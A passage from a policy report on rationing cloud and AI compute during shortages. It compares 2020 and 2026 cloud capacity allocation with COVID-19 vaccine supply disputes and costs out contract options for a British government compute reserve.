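AWS has planned at least one practical test. Becker (2026), in *AWS*, reported on 23 October that the company would disconnect the Brandenburg cloud from its main network the next day. A test is better evidence than a promise, but AWS chose the date and could reconnect the cloud if something failed. The test also couldn't show how the cloud would cope with a year without updates. The security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design of Nitro, but it examined whether Amazon's staff can access customers' data, not whether the cloud can keep running without Amazon.

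There are also doubts about disconnected defence systems. Stanford HAI cites concerns that many European defence agencies may still be exposed to a kill switch because their systems are so closely tied to American suppliers.

Even so, the Brandenburg cloud would give Germany a much better chance of getting compute than an ordinary region would. The companies that own and operate it are German, and its staff live in the EU and are subject to EU law. If the German government ordered them to serve German hospitals first and Amazon's headquarters objected, the staff would have the systems they needed to obey.

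The separation also makes it harder for Amazon to use the servers for customers elsewhere. Ordinary AWS accounts don't work in Brandenburg, so the company can't simply move an American customer's excess work there. But anyone may open a European account, so foreign customers could still compete for the servers in a shortage.

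## How cloud companies shared out capacity in 2020 and 2026

Cloud companies have had at least two widespread capacity shortages, in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic and in 2026. Both times they seem to have chosen for themselves whom to serve, since no government is known to have ordered any of them to favour some customers over others. The two episodes are therefore good evidence of what cloud companies do when left alone, but much weaker evidence of what they would do under a legal order or in a war.

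### Microsoft's priority list of March 2020

When offices and schools closed in March 2020, people moved their meetings and lessons online within days. In Italy, the number of people using Microsoft's Teams for calls and meetings rose by 775% in a month. In a blog post that March, Microsoft said who would get new capacity on Azure, its cloud service, if any region ran short. It put these users first:

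- first responders
- health and emergency management services
- critical government infrastructure
- remote workers who needed the core functions of Teams

A week later Microsoft confirmed the list and named the systems it was monitoring most closely. They included dispatch systems for fire, ambulance and police services, software for managing medical supplies, health screening websites and health record systems.

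The list covered only new capacity, so existing customers could keep what they were already running. Microsoft limited its free offers and capped some resources for new subscribers, who could ask for more. If it couldn't help them immediately, it advised them to try another of its 54 regions. To save capacity in its own products, it made Teams check less often whether users were online, lowered Teams' video resolution, and arranged with game publishers to release large updates at quiet times.

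Microsoft named seven regions under strain: North Europe, West Europe, UK South, France Central, East Asia, South India and Brazil South. In these regions, the success rate for starting some types of server fell below the usual 99.99%, though most attempts still worked. This was a mild shortage, and Microsoft described no case in its posts of a hospital getting servers that another customer wanted. The posts show what the company intended to do, but there is little public evidence of how it would have applied the list in a worse shortage.

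Microsoft wrote the criteria itself, although it said it was working closely with emergency services and critical government agencies. It was also working with governments to keep its data centres staffed, and host states could help by letting technicians travel to work during a lockdown. A government could in theory have asked for priority in return, but Microsoft was already offering priority to public services everywhere.

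Microsoft had commercial reasons to be generous. Refusing servers to an ambulance service in a pandemic would have badly damaged its reputation, and Teams was competing with Zoom for millions of new users. The pandemic also made it unusually easy to agree on who should come first. A shortage caused by demand for AI might last much longer, and a company would have less obvious reasons to put a hospital ahead of a bank.

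### Whether a hospital needed a data centre nearby

Microsoft's criteria applied to any region and had no condition about nationality. Microsoft didn't open a cloud region in Italy until 2023, so Italian health services that used Azure in 2020 had to use servers in other countries. Under the published criteria, they had the same claim to new capacity in those countries as the local hospitals did.

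Britain had Azure data centres, but its main region, UK South, was one of the seven under strain. Hosting data centres was therefore not required for priority, and it did not prevent a shortage.

It did matter to customers that had to keep their data in Britain, because they could not follow Microsoft's advice to look for a less busy region abroad. They could choose only between UK South and the smaller UK West.

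### How scarce compute became in 2026

The second shortage came mainly from AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own and use far more computation than an ordinary chat. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, reports that an hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 in April 2026, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. It also reports that use of OpenAI's models through its developer interface rose from 6 billion to 15 billion tokens a minute between October and the end of March. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write.

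Older chips became more expensive too, although they normally lose value as better ones arrive. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put the price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100 at $2.35 an hour, up almost 40%. In the spring, SemiAnalysis found that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

New capacity did not end the shortage quickly. IP Carrier (2026) quotes an April letter in which Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that AWS had added 3.9 GW of power capacity in 2025. That is almost twice the capacity of all the data centres in Britain, yet AWS still had "unserved demand". Fortune (2026) reported in July that Jassy expected AWS to fall short of demand in 2026 and probably in 2027, despite plans to spend $220 billion on equipment and other capital in 2026.

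AWS also raised its prices for customers who book blocks of GPUs in advance. The July increase, the second of the year, was about 20%, according to The Next Web's *AWS raises GPU prices 20% as the memory crunch bites*. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported that the first came a few months after AWS cut some other GPU prices by up to 45%.

As Phillips (2026) explained in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, GPU rents rose during the year while the token prices that buyers of finished AI services paid fell sharply. Cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic pushed token prices down. A hospital that paid for an AI model by the token was therefore more likely to notice the shortage through outages and usage limits than through its bill.

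By late November the shortage had begun to ease in parts of the market. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had handed back chips and that SpaceX, which rents out large AI data centres, had cut its prices. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* said some start-ups may have rented more capacity than they could use.

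When a cloud company says it has sold out, it means customers have booked its capacity, some of which may be idle. Servers can therefore sit unused while other customers can't get the compute they need.

The timing also matters for governments that want to build. A large British data centre typically takes 34 months, so one approved in April 2026 would open in early 2029. That would be too late if the November easing lasts. It might be soon enough if demand exceeds supply until at least 2029, as Bank of America's analysts expected in April.

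### Large customers bought years ahead

Cloud companies gave the best terms to customers who could make large commitments. CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began to require three-year contracts from smaller customers, who could previously sign for one year. Its larger customers also committed for longer. MarketBeat reports that CoreWeave's typical contract lengthened from about three years to five over two years, and that some ran for six.

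In August 2026 CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that its near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", as Fortune (2026) reported. The company had $104.2 billion of signed business it had not yet billed. That is about ten years of revenue at its second-quarter rate, so customers had bought a lot of capacity that CoreWeave had not yet built.

AWS was in a similar position. In a podcast released on 23 October, Jassy said its capacity was sold out for 2026 and "largely sold out" for 2027, and that "a good chunk" of 2028 had also been sold, according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Amazon had already described its Trainium3 AI chip as nearly fully subscribed, and customers had reserved a significant part of the next version, which was about 18 months from general release.

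Jassy was talking about large blocks of capacity, and added that AWS always keeps some back for customers who buy on demand, for Bedrock (its service for running AI models) and for EC2 (its general service for renting virtual machines). So a small customer could still hope to start a server in 2027, though it might not be easy. InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reported that some engineers were already struggling to get ordinary EC2 machines on demand, and that other cloud companies had similar problems.

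AWS does not seem to have sold all its capacity to the largest bidders. Jassy mentioned in his April letter that two large customers had each asked to buy all of AWS's 2026 capacity on Graviton, its own general-purpose processor. AWS can't have agreed to both. Keeping some capacity for everyone else makes commercial sense, because small customers may grow and a cloud that often turns them away will lose them.

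These sales matter more to the British government than the location of AWS's buildings. Suppose a ministry had asked AWS in November 2026 for 200 MW in 2027, the amount McKinsey expects the whole public sector to need in 2030. Most of the large blocks would already have been sold. Having AWS data centres in Britain would not have given the ministry priority, but a contract signed in 2025 might have secured the capacity.

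### Amazon's engineers and their idle machines

Owners also had to choose between their customers and their own staff. The Information's *AWS Tells Engineers to Cut CPU Waste Amid Crunch* describes a meeting in May 2026 at which AWS leaders told engineers to save capacity however they could, on servers with ordinary processors (CPUs) as well as those with AI chips. Engineers began to shut down idle virtual machines they had used for software development, so that AWS could give the capacity to customers.

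Some of them then had to wait for servers themselves. One said that a request that used to take a few hours now took a few days, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon cracks down on 'CPU waste' among engineers* also reported. Amazon denied that it had changed how it ran AWS. It said it was still meeting the "overwhelming majority" of its internal and external customers' needs, and that it had always asked its teams to use servers efficiently.

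A consultant who helps companies use AWS told The Information that he had seen no shortage of the CPU capacity that customers had committed to by contract. But he said it had become harder to get large amounts of spot capacity, which AWS sells at a deep discount and can take back with two minutes' notice. Amazon's statement did not compare customers with and without contracts. The consultant's account is one unnamed person's experience and covers only CPUs, but it fits the order in which the companies' incentives suggest they would serve customers.

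AWS put its paying customers ahead of its engineers' convenience, but that choice is harder for a company that also needs chips for its own AI research. In 2025 Google set up a council of senior executives to divide its computing capacity between Google Cloud, its AI research unit DeepMind and its consumer products. Noam Shazeer, one of Google's best-known AI researchers, left in the summer of 2026 because he was frustrated with his access to compute. His departure suggests that research did not always get priority, though it doesn't show how much capacity went to cloud customers.

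### Azure regions that turned away new customers

Location did decide who got compute in one common situation, when a cloud region filled up. In February 2026 a developer complained on Microsoft's support forum that he couldn't start virtual machines in UK South or UK West, even though his quota allowed it. Yadav (2026), a moderator there, explained that both regions were short of capacity. Microsoft doesn't promise enough free servers to fill every quota. Yadav added that developer subscriptions could be affected more than those that run live services.

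By April, customers moving their systems to UK South were complaining that Microsoft had refused their requests. Microsoft replied, according to BeBeez, that it adjusts how it allocates resources to ensure "reliable support for existing customer workloads". Van Der Linde, of the IT reseller Bechtle, wrote that Microsoft was restricting new subscriptions in UK South and having staff review every quota request. A hospital could presumably have told a reviewer why it needed the servers, but Microsoft does not appear to have published a list of priorities like the one from 2020.

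Microsoft again pointed customers abroad. Cisilion's *Azure UK South Capacity Constraints* reports that Microsoft preferred Sweden Central for British and Irish customers that spread their work across several separate groups of data centres within a region, so that one failure doesn't stop everything. UK West was still taking new work but did not offer this protection.

Sweden Central did not have spare capacity for long. *EU Azure Regions Capacity* (Finn, 2026), a survey of Azure's European regions, listed it as constrained in June, with Microsoft refusing some AI quota to new customers. Parameter reported that Microsoft was also restricting new subscriptions in the United States, in Northern Virginia and Texas, until at least the middle of 2026. Northern Virginia has more data centre capacity than anywhere else in the world, so even a region that hosts an enormous amount of compute can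 turn new customers away.

UK South had filled up before. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Data Center Dynamics reported that both of Microsoft's British regions had stopped accepting new customers for virtual machines and a database service. The Telegraph blamed Microsoft's agreement to host the Ukrainian government's data, though Data Center Dynamics was somewhat sceptical. If the Telegraph was right, Microsoft was using British servers for a foreign government while turning away new British customers.

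The full regions are the best evidence from 2026 for HM Treasury's side of the argument. More servers in UK South would have helped new customers that couldn't use Sweden because their data had to stay in Britain. But Microsoft put existing customers ahead of new ones, and there is no sign that it gave British customers an advantage in British regions, so a French company already in UK South could keep its servers while a new British company waited.

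### How AI labs rationed their models

Companies that sell access to AI models mostly kept their prices down and limited usage. The Decoder suggests they did so because a price rise would have been risky for labs competing hard for users. The table shows the main changes in the spring of 2026.

| Company | What it changed | Who lost most |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Closed its video app, Sora, partly to free compute for coding and business products | Sora's users |
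| OpenAI | Charged businesses for its coding tool, Codex, by the token, and adjusted its cheaper Plus plan to favour short sessions | People with long, heavy tasks |
| Anthropic | Made Claude's session limits run out faster at busy times on weekdays | Subscribers on cheaper plans |
| GitHub | Set new limits on its coding assistant, Copilot | Heavy users, who had to wait or switch models |
| Windsurf | Replaced credits for its coding tool with daily and weekly quotas | Heavy users who didn't want to buy more |

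Anthropic first encouraged people to use Claude at quieter times by doubling the usual limits outside the busiest weekday hours for two weeks in March (Anthropic, *Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). It then tightened limits during the busiest hours for free, Pro and Max accounts, but not for business plans. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would reach limits they hadn't reached before, but that only about 2% of those on Max 20x, the most expensive individual plan, would notice a real difference.

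These rules didn't mention countries, but they affected some more than others. The busy period ran from 5 to 11 in the morning in California, which was noon to 6 in the evening in Britain and 9 at night to 3 in the morning in Japan. British office workers therefore had the stricter limits for most of the afternoon, while in Tokyo the limits applied when most people were at home or asleep. The location of Anthropic's servers made no difference, so an extra data centre in Slough would not have changed the hours when British subscribers had stricter limits.

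Extra servers anywhere could still help all users, though. Anthropic later rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, with more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced that the company was removing the peak-hour restriction on its coding tool for Pro and Max accounts and doubling the tool's five-hour limits on most paid plans. The contract therefore gave subscribers in Britain more compute too.

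Customers could less easily avoid outages by paying more. Claude's interface for developers was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, which meant almost 23 hours of downtime. At the 99.99% that established cloud companies usually achieve, it would have been down for 13 minutes. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, preferred Anthropic's model but moved to OpenAI because Claude kept going down. A hospital might have benefited more from an arrangement with a second supplier than from a higher place in the first supplier's queue.

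### Limits that depended on the user's country

Some users could not get access to the newest models at any price. *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48%*, by the pseudonymous gmays, counts Anthropic's limited release of a new model that spring among the signs of scarcity. Limiting the release may have saved some compute, but Anthropic's main reason was security. The model was very good at finding weaknesses in software, so Anthropic first gave it to organisations that maintain widely used software, to let them repair the weaknesses before attackers found them. Anthropic chose these organisations for the software they maintained, which has nothing to do with hosting a data centre.

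None of the commercial limits that the labs introduced in the spring depended on users' nationality. The US Commerce Department did block foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, but that was a security measure.

Chinese companies have had a similar experience with Nvidia chips, which they had been renting in data centres across Southeast Asia. Parekh describes new curbs on this remote access. The host countries still have the buildings and the chips, but the curbs limit which foreign customers can use them. Parekh expects that this could leave more compute for American labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI in the short term.

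## What the vaccine shortage shows about location and contract

In early 2021, many governments had paid for COVID-19 vaccines made in other countries, and there were far too few doses for everyone. Several governments interfered in this shortage, whereas none is known to have interfered in the cloud shortages of 2020 and 2026. The vaccine shortage is therefore the best recent evidence of what happens when one country has a contract and another has the factory.

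The table compares four cases. COVAX was an international scheme that bought vaccines, mainly for poorer countries.

| Case | Host of the factory | Who had contracts | Who got doses first | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca's plant in Oxford | Britain | Britain and the EU | Britain | Mainly an earlier contract |
| AstraZeneca doses bottled in Italy | Italy | The EU and Australia | The EU | An EU export law |
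| Serum Institute | India | India, COVAX and Britain | India | Mainly politics |
| American vaccine factories | United States | The United States, Canada and others | The United States | Contracts backed by law |

### Two contracts for one vaccine

In April 2020 British officials recommended working with Merck, an American company, to manufacture Oxford University's vaccine. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, refused. Hancock (2025) recalls in *Sixth Witness Statement of Matt Hancock* that the deal would only have let Britain "expect" access to the first batches, and that he feared the United States would use its own laws to claim doses. The university turned to AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge. Hancock insisted on exclusive access to the first 100 million doses and wanted as much production as possible to be in Britain.

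Hancock was defending his own record, but his fear of American law was reasonable. He also made sure Britain had a contract for what the British factories produced, rather than relying on their location alone.

Britain had been planning a public vaccine centre at Harwell in Oxfordshire since 2018, with £65 million of government money. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry (2025) heard that the centre was planned to produce between one and three million doses within three months in an emergency. Even if it had been finished, it would have supplied only a small part of what Britain ordered from AstraZeneca.

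The EU signed its contract, the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020), on 27 August 2020. Britain's main contract, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Supply Agreement for AZD1222* (2020), is dated a day later. AstraZeneca's chief executive, Pascal Soriot, nevertheless said that Britain had signed first and would be supplied first, which he called "fair enough", according to EU Reporter. His claim had some basis, because AstraZeneca's licence from Oxford took effect on 17 May 2020 and already gave the British government certain rights. DW's *EU seeks fines for AstraZeneca over COVID vaccine delays* reports that a lawyer for the company later argued that the May agreement gave Britain priority for 100 million doses.

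Both supply contracts required AstraZeneca to make its "best reasonable efforts". Both defined these, in almost the same words, as the efforts a company of similar size and resources would make given the urgent need for a vaccine. Missing a delivery target would therefore not necessarily break either contract.

The EU's contract with AstraZeneca had two clauses that seemed to protect the EU against British priority. One counted the United Kingdom as part of the EU for the purpose of choosing factories. In the other, the company promised that it had no obligation to anyone else that would "impede the complete fulfillment" of the contract.

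In January 2021 AstraZeneca announced that it would deliver far fewer vaccine doses to the EU than planned. It had committed to do its best to supply 300 million by the end of June, but it cut this to 100 million, according to Euronews (2021). Meanwhile it reserved for Britain the output of its most productive factory, which Oxford Biomedica ran in Oxford.

### What the Brussels court gave the EU

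The European Commission sued AstraZeneca in Brussels, and the court accepted most of its arguments, but the EU gained few extra doses. The Commission's *Belgian Court orders AstraZeneca to deliver vaccine doses to the EU* (2021) quotes the ruling of 18 June 2021, in which the judge found that the Oxford factory produced twice as much as each of three others, that AstraZeneca had deliberately not used it to supply the EU, and that the company's obligations to Britain conflicted with its promises to the Commission.

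The court ordered AstraZeneca to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September, in addition to the 30.2 million from the first quarter, or pay €10 for each missing dose. The Commission had asked for 90 million by the end of June. AstraZeneca had delivered more than 40 million of the 50 million by the date of the ruling, so the order added little to what it was already going to deliver.

Both sides claimed victory. AstraZeneca (2021) stressed the court's finding that the Commission had "no exclusivity or right of priority" over other customers. CHEManager, a trade publication, reported that the judge did not consider the delivery commitment necessarily binding, but was concerned about why the company had missed it. The Commission replied that AstraZeneca could no longer cite its obligations to Britain as a reason not to supply the EU from its Oxford factory. But the judge refused to impose measures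 in advance to make the company use the factory, because there was no evidence yet that the company would disobey.

The two sides settled that September. A notice from the European Commission sets out a timetable that ended with 65 million doses due by March 2022, and capped rebates for late deliveries. The EU was therefore due to get its 300 million doses about nine months later than it had hoped. A compute customer with a similar contract might also win in court after the worst of the shortage had passed.

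Britain came first mainly because of its early contract. It did not need an export ban, and ministers denied having one. The factory's location probably helped too, because no other government could stop the doses from reaching British patients. These causes are hard to separate because Britain was the host state, AstraZeneca's home state and the customer with the earliest claim. With an American company's data centre in Slough, Britain would start with only the advantage of being the host state.

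### The one shipment that the EU stopped

On 30 January 2021, soon after AstraZeneca announced the cuts, the EU began requiring companies that had contracts with it to get a licence before exporting COVID-19 vaccines. A company applied to the member state where it had produced the doses, and that state had to follow the Commission's opinion. Exports to many poorer countries and to COVAX were exempt.

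Italy used the scheme in March to stop 250,700 AstraZeneca doses from leaving for Australia, even though Australia had a valid contract. The doses had been bottled at a plant in Anagni, near Rome. Italy's foreign ministry said Australia was not a "vulnerable" country, the EU was short of vaccines and the shipment was large compared with what AstraZeneca had supplied to Italy.

This is good evidence that location matters, and so is Australia's experience with domestic production. Its agreement with AstraZeneca covered 3.8 million imported doses and 50 million that the Australian company CSL would make in Melbourne. By April, 3.1 million of the imported doses had still not arrived, but CSL had begun to deliver. The Commission pointed out that it had refused only one shipment. However, a company that expects a refusal may not apply, so the number of refusals probably understates the scheme's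 effect.

The EU still approved 380 export requests by 24 March, covering about 43 million doses. The next day the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, told EU leaders that 77 million doses had left the EU since the start of December, compared with 88 million that member states had received. About 21 million of the exported doses had gone to Britain, many of them from Pfizer's factory in Belgium. Hosting some of the world's largest vaccine factories gave the EU the option to keep doses, but it rarely did so, and it vaccinated its people more slowly than Britain did.

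One reason was that the EU's factories needed foreign supplies. Pfizer's Belgian plant used fatty molecules called lipids from a company in Yorkshire, and Pfizer reportedly warned the Commission that Britain could retaliate by withholding them.

### India's need and COVAX's contract

The Serum Institute in Pune, the world's largest vaccine maker by volume, was supposed to supply much of the developing world. Its licence from AstraZeneca covered one billion doses for low- and middle-income countries, including 400 million before the end of 2020, according to *Oxford University's COVID-19 vaccine* (University of Oxford). COVAX relied on Serum for most of its early supply.

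In March 2021 infections rose sharply in India and Serum's exports almost stopped. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that bought doses for COVAX, announced on 25 March that Serum's deliveries would be delayed. COVAX had received 28 million doses from Serum and had expected up to 90 million more by the end of April. UNICEF, which delivered the vaccines, estimated in May that COVAX would be 190 million doses short by the end of June. Serum did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November.

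Indian officials denied banning exports, and no court ruled on whether COVAX or India had the better claim to the doses. The government wanted them for its own people, and Serum, an Indian company with its factories in India, had little choice but to agree. Serum's chief executive, Adar Poonawalla, said in April that AstraZeneca had sent him a legal notice about the delays, but the notice did not restart exports.

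Britain lost doses too. It was expecting 10 million of its AstraZeneca doses from Serum in Pune, but only 5 million arrived before the exports stopped. By contrast, it got the doses it had ordered from Oxford ahead of the EU. The customer and the vaccine were the same in both cases, so this is about as close as the pandemic came to a controlled comparison.

The comparison counts against the simplest version of Alderson's argument, that a contract can secure supply from anywhere. But Britain's Pfizer doses show that a contract can work well without a local factory. Delivery depends on whether the host government has a strong reason to keep the goods, as India did, and a quick way to do so.

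### American orders reached factories abroad

The United States bought vaccines early, contracting in the summer of 2020 for 100 million doses each from Pfizer and Moderna. To support these purchases, American agencies had used the Defense Production Act to put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies by December 2020. That month President Trump issued an executive order declaring that Americans should have priority access to the vaccines their government had bought.

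The United States never formally banned vaccine exports, but very few doses left the country in the first months. Canada had a contract with Pfizer, which had a large factory in neighbouring Michigan, but Canada's Pfizer doses came from Belgium until May 2021. Pfizer had promised the American government so many doses that it had little American output left to sell abroad.

The ratings also affected factories in other countries. Vaccine makers everywhere needed American filters and sterile plastic bags for growing cells, and the suppliers had to fill rated orders first. In April 2021 Poonawalla publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials. The White House promised India supplies later that month. In June it removed the priority ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines American regulators had not authorised, so that suppliers could choose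 which orders to fill first.

Hosting the Serum Institute therefore let India keep finished doses, but it did not secure the foreign materials India needed to make more. A country that hosts data centres would have the same difficulty getting accelerators if American agencies put priority ratings on orders for them.

### A customs officer cannot hold back compute

Italy could keep Australia's doses because they were physical goods that AstraZeneca needed a licence to export. When a data centre in Slough does work for a bank in Frankfurt, the request arrives over a cable, usually encrypted, and the answer goes back the same way a moment later, so customs officers have no shipment to stop.

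Ministers could tell network companies to block foreign traffic, but that alone would not help a British hospital. Local nurses can use vaccine doses that are barred from leaving the country, whereas servers cut off from foreign customers sit idle until the operator reassigns them. A host state therefore has to command the operator, which is harder if the company is foreign.

Most of the governments that kept vaccines at home were dealing with companies based in their own countries. Serum is Indian, Pfizer and Moderna are American, and AstraZeneca has its headquarters in Britain. Italy is the clearest case of a host acting against a company based elsewhere, and it did so by blocking exports. Its position most resembles Britain's with the American hyperscalers, but its case is the least useful precedent for compute, because customers abroad can use a data centre without anything being shipped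 to them.

The American system is a better model, because a priority rating doesn't depend on stopping anything at a border. It could also work much faster for compute than it did for vaccines, because a cloud company can move capacity between customers within seconds, whereas AstraZeneca needed about three months to make a batch.

The same speed makes an order easier to evade. A company could put the NHS first while officials were watching and give the servers back to other customers overnight. The Brussels court could count doses and set a penalty for each missing one, but officials checking an order about compute would need the operator's own records of who had used which servers, and someone who could understand them.

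### Lost hours and foreign suppliers

A government can stockpile vaccines, even ones it doesn't yet need. By March 2021 the United States had tens of millions of AstraZeneca doses at various stages of production, although its regulators had not authorised the vaccine. It lent about 4 million to Canada and Mexico that month and in April offered to share up to 60 million with other countries. The delay meant that many people abroad waited longer for a vaccine, but most of the doses were still usable.

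Nobody can store an hour of unused compute. If a government orders a cloud company to hold back 200 MW in case hospitals need it, that capacity is wasted whenever they don't, unless the company can lend the servers to someone else. This gives a host state less reason to hoard compute, but it also makes late delivery worse for the customer. The EU could still use some of the vaccine doses that came months late, but a hospital that had no AI service in March can't make up for it with a double allowance in December.

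A finished dose also needs little more than a refrigerator and someone to inject it. A data centre is closer to a vaccine factory, because it depends on foreign suppliers for as long as it runs. But Serum could keep working for a while with the filters and bags it had in stock, whereas a cloud region could lose its foreign login system instantly. A host state that interfered with an American cloud company would therefore have even more reason to fear retaliation than the EU had when it allowed most of its vaccines to be exported.

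## Reserving compute by contract

Alderson wants the government to "contractually lock in the compute" it needs, but doesn't say what kind of contract he means. Cloud companies sell several arrangements that sound like reservations, but some of them don't set aside any servers for the buyer.

### What each kind of contract promises

| Arrangement | What the supplier promises | Weakness in a shortage |
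|---|---|---|
| On-demand | A machine, if one is free | None may be free |
| Interruptible | A spare machine at a discount | The supplier can take it back at short notice |
| Discount commitment | A lower price for one or three years | It may hold no capacity |
| Capacity reservation | A number of machines of one type in one place | The supplier may have no room for new reservations |
| Dedicated hardware | Particular servers that only one customer uses | A broken server may have no replacement |
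| Capacity block | Accelerators between two fixed dates | The customer loses them on the last day |
| Take-or-pay agreement | A large amount for several years | The buyer pays even for what it doesn't use |
| Call option | Capacity if the buyer asks for it | The supplier may have promised the same servers to others |
| Priority tier | A level of service from an AI model | The supplier may have to withdraw the model |

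On-demand customers can't count on getting the most powerful chips even in normal times. Google Cloud's *Capacity overview* lists only the company's more general GPUs as available on demand. Customers who want the larger clusters have to reserve them, accept interruptible machines, or wait until some come free and then keep them for at most a week.

A ministry could also easily buy a discount when it meant to reserve capacity. AWS sells regional Reserved Instances for terms of one or three years. Despite the name, they lower the customer's price but reserve no capacity, as AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* explains. Google Cloud also offers lower prices to customers who commit to paying for a minimum amount for one or three years, according to its *Resource-based committed use discounts*. A ministry with only the AWS discount would have to compete for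 servers with every other on-demand customer and would still owe the money it had committed.

The customer needs a capacity reservation to be sure of having servers. At AWS, this covers a specified number of machines of one type in one Availability Zone, a group of data centres within a region. Microsoft Azure's *On-demand capacity reservation* describes a similar product, which lasts until the customer deletes it. Neither requires a long commitment, but the customer has to make the reservation before the shortage. AWS's *CreateCapacityReservation* states that a request can fail if AWS doesn't have enough capacity.

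AWS lets customers reserve some machines up to 120 days ahead, but not the P family, which contains its most powerful Nvidia chips. Customers can now cancel these reservations, though AWS may charge them, according to its *Amazon EC2 Future-dated Capacity Reservations Now Supports Cancellation* (2026).

Customers can book those chips in capacity blocks. According to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*, they can book up to eight weeks ahead but cannot cancel, and each organisation can have at most 256 machines on any date, or 2,048 GPUs at eight per machine. A block can last at most 182 days, according to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*. These terms are better suited to a company with a model to train than to a health service that wants protection all year.

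Google's larger reservations can run for years. Under Google Cloud's *Reserve capacity through your account team*, the customer specifies the type of machine, the number, the location and the dates. It pays for the whole period whether or not it uses the machines, and can't cancel once Google has begun to prepare them. For some types, Google replaces faulty machines itself, so the customer is in effect buying an amount of capacity. For others, the customer gets full access to particular machines and has to manage repairs. A hospital would usually prefer the first arrangement because it doesn't need particular machines. A government that fears foreign interference may prefer the second because it can locate the machines it uses.

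Very large buyers sign take-or-pay agreements, which commit them to pay for an agreed amount of compute even if they need less. Aran Khanna describes the terms for Nvidia's B300 chips as a two-year commitment with 25% to 30% paid up front (Stevens, 2026, *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era*). Khanna runs Archera, which insures customers against unused commitments, so he has a reason to stress how demanding the terms are. He also points out that new chips arrive every year, so a three-year contract can leave the buyer with old ones.

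With a call option, the government would pay a smaller fee for the right to demand capacity later. Google's overview includes no such product, so a government would have to negotiate one. The United States has a similar arrangement for aircraft, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet. Airlines promise planes for emergencies and in return become eligible for peacetime government business. The Pentagon has called on them three times, most recently in August 2021 for the evacuation from Afghanistan. The arrangement works partly because the airlines earn money from the planes in the meantime. A cloud company could rent the optioned servers to customers who accept interruption, but the contract would have to forbid it from promising those servers to anyone else.

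Frontier labs sell priority access to models rather than machines. In 2025, OpenAI's Scale Tier let customers buy a set number of tokens per minute from a specific model version for at least 30 days, with a 99.9% uptime commitment. Anthropic's Priority Tier offered terms of one to twelve months and a 99.5% uptime target. Over 90 days, 99.9% uptime allows about two hours of downtime, and 99.5% allows almost 11. Letting the lab choose the servers is convenient for customers, but the contract gives them little protection if a government makes the lab withdraw the model, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026.

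### What 10,000 accelerators would cost

On DSIT's figures, the British public sector could need about 200,000 high-end GPUs by 2030, equivalent to about 3% of the government's 6 GW estimate. Suppose ministers decide that 10,000 GPUs, a twentieth of that number, would keep the most important services running.

AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* provides a published price for each chip. A year has 8,760 hours, so 10,000 H100s in London at $4.72 an hour would cost:

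10,000 × 8,760 × $4.72 = about $413 million a year

| Chip | Where AWS offers it at this price | Price per hour | 10,000 for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | London and other regions outside the US | $4.72 | $413 million |
| H200 | London and most other regions | $5.97 | $523 million |
| B200 | Several American regions and Mumbai | $12.355 | $1.08 billion |
| B300 | American regions | $14.04 | $1.23 billion |

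The newer chips are less expensive than their hourly prices suggest, because the government would need fewer of them. A B300 costs three times as much per hour as an H100, but it has about three and a half times the memory and computes much faster.

Converge Digest's *AWS Raises EC2 Prices by About 20% for AI GPU Reservations* (2026) reported the same prices for the period from 1 July, and AWS planned to update them again in October. These prices are only a guide to what a government would pay, because the limit of 2,048 GPUs is too low for it to book this reserve in capacity blocks. It would need to negotiate, and a long contract should be cheaper. At the $2.35 an hour that SemiAnalysis reported in the spring for one-year rentals, 10,000 H100s would cost $206 million a year.

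The government can recover much of the cost if it uses the reserve in normal times. For example, universities could train models on it, and the NHS could analyse scans overnight. The table values this work at what the government would otherwise have paid AWS for the same hours.

| What happens to the reserve in normal times | Saving | Net cost |
|---|---|---|
| It stands idle | None | $413 million |
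| Public bodies use half of it | $207 million | $207 million |
| Public bodies use four fifths of it | $331 million | $83 million |
| The government resells all of it at 70% of the price | $289 million | $124 million |

Reselling reserved capacity may be difficult. AWS's standard customer agreement forbids resale, and ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks companies' terms, recorded a change in July that explicitly banned it for on-demand capacity reservations. AWS may cancel a reservation or shut down the machines if it suspects resale. A government that wanted to resell would have to negotiate an exception. Sharing is easier, because AWS lets customers share these reservations with other accounts and Google lets up to 100 projects in one organisation use the same reserved capacity.

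Archera's insurance could also reduce the cost, since it pays the difference when a customer uses less than it has committed to buy. But it doesn't cover a supplier's failure to deliver, so a ministry that wanted that protection would need a different policy.

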